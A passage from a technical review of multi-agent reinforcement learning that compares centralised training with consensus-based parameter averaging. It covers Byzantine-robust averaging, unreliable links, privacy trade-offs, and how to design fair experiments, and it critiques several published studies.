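Hairi, Fang and colleagues also propose a TD method with trimmed averaging for fully linked teams of at least 3f + 1 agents. They prove that the honest agents come to agree, but only for critics with a single parameter, and the value the agents agree on may keep changing.

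In a test with ten agents, two of them malicious, the critics had 40 features and evaluated a fixed random policy. Even under the most carefully designed attack, trimming had about the same prediction error as plain averaging had without an attack. With Krum, which keeps only the set of parameters closest to the others, the agents came to agree on poor predictions.

### When only the links are unreliable

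Exact recovery is possible if all the agents are honest and an attacker can only alter or block their messages. In Lee and Panagou's method, each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which forward them to their own neighbours. The recipient compares the copies that arrive by different routes and accepts the most common version if enough copies of it arrive.

In a fully linked team of four, each agent can receive another's parameters directly and through each of the other two teammates. If an attacker can corrupt one transmission per learning step, at least two of the three copies are correct, so the recipient accepts any version that arrives at least twice. If the critics and reward models use linear functions, they then converge to the same values as without an attack.

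With up to F corrupted transmissions per step, the method uses a threshold r greater than 2F. Any two agents must have either at least r or at most r − 2F − 1 routes of one or two links between them. This gap ensures that both agents accept each other's messages or neither does, which keeps the mixing matrix balanced. The pairs with at least r routes must also connect the whole team. Unlike robustness, these conditions are easy to check by computer.

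Forwarding raises the number of messages in the team of four from 12 to at least 36. Digital signatures would detect altered messages with less overhead, but they can't recover messages that the attacker blocks.

### Privacy makes lies harder to detect

Figura, Lin and colleagues screen messages with almost the same formula that a curious neighbour would use to recover rewards. They prove that the estimated TD errors become exact once the agents' critics agree. An agent that can check a neighbour's TD error this way can also work out much of that neighbour's private reward, so hiding the error would disable the defence.

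Secret sharing leads to the same problem. If agent 3 in the earlier example enters 25 instead of −5, the total rises from 14 to 44. Its pieces still look random, so teammates can't identify an extreme value to trim or tell who changed the total. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden number lies within an allowed range, but not that it is true, and they require extra computation.

Noise also makes false messages harder to detect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each message contains noise with a standard deviation of 4.85. A Byzantine agent that adds 5 to each of its messages wouldn't stand out in any single round. In a team of twenty, this would raise the average by 0.25, a quarter of the reward range. Teammates could detect the shift by averaging many of the agent's messages, but doing the same with honest agents' messages would reveal more about them.

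PPDAC avoids part of this conflict by limiting what an agent can send. A Byzantine agent can misreport its preference, but it has only one vote on each pair of periods. This limit also discards information about how much each agent gains or loses.

### The central trainer as a single point of failure

An attacker who takes over a central trainer can read all the data it receives and send any policy to any agent. Consensus removes this single target, but without a defence such as trimming, any one agent can take over the team's learning.

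Suppose every machine has an independent 1% chance of coming under an attacker's control. With a central trainer, the chance of a complete takeover is then 1%. In a team of twenty agents using plain consensus, the chance that at least one is compromised is 18%. If the team can tolerate one compromised agent, the chance that two or more are compromised is 1.7%, close to the central trainer's 1%.

A central trainer also has to deal with Byzantine agents, but it has more ways to limit the damage. It can compare an agent's reported reward with that agent's observations and actions, and an agent can't send different reports to different neighbours. If the trainer rejects rewards outside 0 to 1, one false report in a team of twenty can change the average by at most 0.05. The impossibility proof still applies, because the trainer can't detect a false private reward if it is plausible.

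An ordinary breakdown of a central trainer stops training until a backup takes over, although CTDE agents can keep using their latest policies. Networked agents can continue training without a failed teammate as long as the remaining network is connected and they adjust their mixing weights.

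## Testing the two schemes against each other

It takes an experiment to find out which scheme will give a team better policies, because proofs and byte counts are not enough. But published experiments often leave out information that readers need to interpret the results.

### Three arms instead of two

A trial needs at least three groups of runs, or arms: a central trainer, consensus and independent learning. Suppose the central trainer scores 90 and consensus scores 88. If independent learners score 50 on the same task, averaging has recovered most of what central training adds. If they also score 88, averaging has achieved nothing and the team could have saved the traffic. A simple measure is

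share of the gap recovered = (consensus − independent) / (central − independent)

By this measure, DNA-MARL's actor-critic version closed 93% of the gap on the Tag task. The measure means little when the gap is no larger than the variation between runs.

The independent arm should differ from the consensus arm only in the exchange of parameters. The easiest way to do this is to run the same program with each agent giving all the weight to its own parameters. If the consensus agents can see their teammates' actions, the independent learners should see them too.

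A fourth arm, in which every agent receives the exact average, shows whether a sparse network is making consensus perform worse. If exact averaging does no better than independent learning, adding links or communication rounds is unlikely to help.

Many centralised methods also share parameters between agents. Running the centralised trainer with and without parameter sharing separates the effect of a shared policy from that of a central critic.

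### Matching experience, traffic and effort

Every method in the comparison should get the same number of environment steps, but some algorithms can reuse old experience and others can't. Bhustali and colleagues gave algorithms that reuse experience 2.5 million steps and those that need fresh data 20 million. That is reasonable in a simulator, where steps run quickly, but a team of real robots has to physically carry out every step. It is safer to compare central and consensus versions of the same algorithm.

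The trial should also set a limit on total traffic in bytes, counting relayed messages. In the earlier example of twenty agents on a ring, 1 GB allows 12 updates with five rounds of critic consensus, 58 with a trainer on the ring, and 290 with a trainer that has direct links. Within that limit, both schemes should be allowed to compress their messages or send them less often.

Consensus adds settings to tune, such as the mixing weights and the number of rounds, so every arm should get the same number of tuning runs. The final runs should use new random seeds. Bhustali and colleagues tuned their algorithms on one of four maintenance systems and used the same settings on the others.

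They trained each algorithm with ten seeds, tested every run at 11 points with 100,000 simulated episodes per test, and kept the best point. Their table of costs gives only the best of the ten runs. This shows what an algorithm can achieve, but it favours algorithms whose results vary a lot. It would also favour an algorithm trained with more seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of five. The average over all runs is more useful to a team that can train only once.

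Finally, at least one task should have private rewards. If every agent already receives the team's reward, averaging critics can pool experience, but there are no missing rewards for it to supply. The DNA-MARL tests had private rewards, as did the wireless-access test, in which reward consensus came within 1% of central training. The first of the deep-critic experiments described earlier did not, and neither did most of the comparisons below.

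### Averaging critics when the reward is common

In a student project at ETH Zurich, Bolliger and colleagues compared central MADDPG with three decentralised versions: one with hard consensus updates, one with soft updates and, as a necessary control, one without any exchange of parameters.

In the decentralised versions, each agent's critic takes the agent's own observation and the team's true joint action as input. MADDPG's learning target also requires the teammates' next actions, so each agent learns a surrogate policy that predicts the whole team's actions from the agent's own observation. The agent uses its own part of this output to act and the rest to compute the target.

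The agents had to cover as many landmarks as there were agents, without colliding.

| Agents | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | Central MADDPG finished with the highest score |
| 3 | 300,000 | Central MADDPG finished with the highest score |
| 4 | 400,000 | Similar final scores; central MADDPG learned more slowly |
| 5 | 500,000 | Similar final scores; central MADDPG learned more slowly |
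| 10 | 300,000 | Central MADDPG and hard consensus were unstable; the other two were stable |

Agents that exchanged critics never did better than agents that trained without an exchange. A trial comparing only centralised training and consensus would not have shown this, and the ties between those two schemes with four and five agents might have looked like a success for consensus.

Those ties are also less impressive than they sound. When Bolliger and colleagues watched the trained agents, they found useful policies only in teams of two and three, so in larger teams the two schemes tied at a poor level of performance. Central MADDPG still seemed to be improving when the ten-agent run ended, and they lacked the resources to repeat it. They don't report how many seeds they used for the smaller teams.

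The design also gave consensus little chance to help. All the agents received the same reward, so their critics had no private rewards to combine. Each agent kept 99.9% of its own critic in every round of averaging, so three agents would need about 460 rounds to halve their critics' disagreement, even if learning stopped.

Stronger averaging made things worse, however. When Bolliger and colleagues gave the neighbours a total weight of 5%, which would halve the disagreement among three agents in about 9 rounds, the networked versions learned more slowly. Hard consensus became unstable with three agents and failed to converge in larger teams. One possible reason is that each critic evaluates a different surrogate policy for the team, so averaging mixes predictions about different policies. The results are a good reason not to add critic averaging to this version of MADDPG when the reward is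 common, but they provide little evidence about teams with private rewards.

### Pooling experience among identical agents

Malucelli, Domini and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor-Based Decentralized Training Strategies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer benefit. They trained four identical agents to gather scattered items using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network predicts the value of each action. Each agent could see its three nearest teammates and three nearest items, and exchanged information with its two nearest neighbours.

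| Method | What an agent takes from its neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | The average of their network parameters | Close to central training |
| Experience sharing | One stored experience from each | Close to central training |
| "Consensus" | A copy of the better-scoring neighbour's network | Similar to independent learning |

Agents trained centrally learned faster than independent learners and finished the task sooner. Averaging and experience sharing closed most of this gap and also made learning more stable. Malucelli and colleagues show this in learning curves but don't list final scores, so readers can't calculate exactly how much of the gap was closed.

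The trained policies were then run in teams of 8, 16 and 32 agents. Independently trained agents took longer to finish and their times varied more, while agents trained with averaging or experience sharing kept up with centrally trained ones.

The benefit probably came from pooling experience. Every agent that could see an item earned 100 when any agent collected it, so the largest part of the reward was already shared. The agents were also interchangeable, which makes a common policy less of a drawback.

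The "consensus" method may have done poorly because, according to the paper's formula, each agent copies the best network among its neighbours without comparing it with its own. The best agent in the team therefore replaces its network with a worse one, and the best network is lost unless a neighbour copies it in the same round. Letting agents keep their own network when it scores highest would fix this.

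The formula for averaging has a different problem. It adds a fraction α of the neighbours' average to an agent's parameters without first shrinking the agent's own. If all the agents already agree and α is 0.1, every exchange makes their parameters 10% larger, and after ten exchanges they are 2.6 times as large. The usual rule avoids this:

θⁱ ← (1 − α)θⁱ + α × (average of the neighbours' θ)

Since averaging worked well in the experiments, the program may have used this rule.

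MAPPO did worse than independent learning in this test, but that is weak evidence against central critics. Training lasted 50 episodes of up to 300 steps, or 15,000 steps at most, which is very little for a method that can't reuse old experience. The number of runs is also unclear, because Malucelli and colleagues describe six methods with ten seeds each, which makes 60 training runs, but they count 42.

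Each exchange took less than 25 MB, even with ten neighbours. Experience sharing performed similarly to parameter averaging and used much less data. The advantage of parameter averaging would be privacy, because experience sharing sends an agent's observations, actions and rewards directly to its neighbours.

### When agents also communicate after training

The most impressive scores for a distributed method come from DG-MAPPO, by Shaik and colleagues. Each agent has its own policy and critic, and all agents receive the team's reward. An attention network learns how much weight to give each of the observation summaries that neighbours pass on. The agents average only this network's parameters.

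Shaik and colleagues compared DG-MAPPO with three centralised methods on ten StarCraft maps. DG-MAPPO had the highest or joint-highest win rate on nine of them. The table shows the results for five of the harder maps.

| Map | MAPPO | Best of the three central methods | DG-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| 25 marines on each side | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
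| Mixed team of 10 | 81.8% | 91.2% | 98.9% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.4% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 84.3% | 85.3% | 91.9% |

Some of these leads are too small to interpret. On the last map, the standard deviation was 19.4 points for MAPPO and 10.7 for DG-MAPPO. If these figures describe the variation between training runs, five runs of each method would give the 7.6-point difference a standard error of about 10 points. Each method would need about 34 runs for the same difference to be twice its standard error. Shaik and colleagues also took the central methods' StarCraft scores from earlier papers, so the methods may have had different amounts of experience and tuning.

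A bigger problem is that only DG-MAPPO's agents communicate while playing. An agent that receives information from its teammates about enemies it can't see has an advantage, however it was trained. A fair test of the training scheme would compare DG-MAPPO with centralised training of the same communicating agents.

DG-MAPPO scored lower in the short-range tests described earlier, which cut the communication range from 9 units to 4. Even with the maximum number of hops, the win rate fell by 11 points on the hydralisk map, where training lasted twice as long, and by 6 points with the mixed team. This suggests that messages during play account for part of the method's success. But the paper also calls the change a "clipped sight range", so the agents may also have seen less.

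The main comparison can't show whether averaging parameters helped, because it includes neither independent learners nor agents that exchange summaries without averaging. The closest evidence is a test on the hydralisk map, which added a penalty that pushes neighbours towards similar summaries. The penalty improved results substantially when messages could travel six hops, but only slightly with one hop. Agreement may matter more over several hops because each agent has to interpret summaries that others have already combined. However, the penalty acts on summaries, so it doesn't directly test parameter averaging.

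In another test, Shaik and colleagues ran the central methods themselves, which makes that comparison fairer. Six agents each controlled one joint of a simulated running robot and communicated only with the agents at adjacent joints. With three hops, DG-MAPPO learned about as fast as the central methods, and with six it did better. But its agents again had the advantage of communicating while they acted.

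### Comparing with the best possible plan

Centralised training is an imperfect benchmark because the policies it produces may be far from optimal. The maintenance systems of Bhustali and colleagues are small enough for a computer to find a near-optimal central plan. The table shows how much more the policies trained with MAPPO (central critic) and IPPO (local critic) cost than that plan. It also includes a simple rule of inspecting components at regular intervals and repairing those that look too damaged.

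| Components that must work | MAPPO, best run | IPPO, best run | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.1% | 0.2% | 22% |
| Any three | 2.1% | 2.2% | 18% |
| Any two | 6.8% | 5.3% | 15% |
| Any one | 7.4% | 8.6% | 39% |

MAPPO and IPPO never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points, and IPPO did better when two components had to work. Both fell well short of the plan when the system had spare components. Therefore, replacing the central critic with a consensus critic would probably have made little difference here.

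More information wouldn't necessarily close the remaining gap either. In another method, every agent's policy could use information about all four components, even after training. Its best run still cost 6.8% more than the plan when one working component was enough. The agents shared the same information but chose their repairs separately, which made it hard to coordinate which of them should act.

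The study has no consensus arm. Its agents also share parameters, as in the StarCraft comparison of MAPPO and IPPO, so it doesn't measure what fully independent learners would lose. But it does show why a trial needs a pilot run. On a task where central and local critics perform this similarly, even a perfect consensus critic could improve very little on local critics, and detecting any benefit would take a very large number of runs.

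### Consensus without parameter averaging

Some studies with "consensus" in the title don't test the training schemes. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, simulate buildings that share a limit on their average use of grid electricity. Each building can also use a battery or postpone some of its demand.

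A number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts like an extra price on grid electricity. Each building has its own copy and updates it at every step:

λⁱ ← λⁱ + α (own grid use − equal share of the limit)

The value can't fall below zero. With consensus, the building then moves its λ towards the average of its neighbours' values.

Suppose two buildings may use 4 units in total, a share of 2 each. One uses 3 and the other uses 1, which meets the limit exactly. If α is 0.01 and the buildings exchange no messages, the first building's λ rises by 0.01 per step, although the team doesn't need to save more. The second building's λ falls until it reaches zero. With averaging, the two changes cancel out and the shared λ stays the same.

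Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained the policies in advance, with λ as one of their inputs, and then ran the same policies with and without consensus for 3,000 steps. Both versions stayed below the limit of 27% of peak demand, but without consensus the buildings did so by postponing more and more demand. The multipliers of the two buildings with the highest demand rose to the maximum of 15. With consensus, the multipliers converged and the backlog stayed stable.

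Because the policies were identical, the messages must have caused the difference. The experiment is unusually clean, but it doesn't test whether averaging parameters trains better policies. The buildings also don't affect one another's states, unlike robots that push the same crate.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report costs within 0.2% of those with central coordination. They also report tests with up to 1,000 agents. Their comparison with MAPPO, MADDPG and two other methods is less informative because those methods had to use fixed multipliers, while the consensus method could adjust its own. A central machine could also adjust a single multiplier if each building reported its grid use.

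The averaging rule gives equal weight to each of a building's neighbours, so the best-connected buildings have too much influence, as in the earlier example of three agents in a line. If those buildings use little electricity and the others use a lot, the common price will settle too low and the team can exceed its limit. Metropolis weights would prevent this.

In robot control, "consensus" can also mean that vehicles meet at the same place. In *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters*, Mahran, Gamal and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated quadcopters to do this. Each had its own policy, which took the relative positions and velocities of two neighbours as input. Over ten runs, the quadcopters met after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for a single controller that flew all three.

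With only three quadcopters, each one's two neighbours were the rest of the team, so the network didn't restrict what each one could see. The quadcopters also didn't average parameters. They trained with MASAC, which Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list among the methods with a joint critic, so even the "distributed" policies may have been trained centrally.

Mahran and colleagues also reused the three policies in larger swarms without further training, giving each quadcopter two neighbours. A swarm of 50 quadcopters took 4.2 minutes to meet, a swarm of 100 took 12.5 minutes and a swarm of 250 took 32 minutes. Information has to travel further in a larger swarm, as it does in parameter averaging on a long ring. They didn't test the central controller at these sizes.

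### From simulation to real networks

All the comparisons in this section used simulations, so they don't show how the two schemes perform on real networks. A simulator delivers every message on time unless its designers add faults, and the same fault can affect the schemes differently. A central trainer can request a lost upload again or learn from the other agents' data, but in parameter consensus, messages lost in only one direction between neighbours can bias the team's objective without any obvious sign.

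A trial on hardware should record every byte sent, including headers and repeated messages, as well as waiting time and energy use. It should also measure how far the agents' parameters disagree and whether their average drifts when messages get lost. Switching off one machine during training would test how a breakdown affects each scheme. In the centralised arm, that machine should be the trainer in some runs and an ordinary agent in others. In the consensus arm, it should sometimes be an agent that links two parts of the network.
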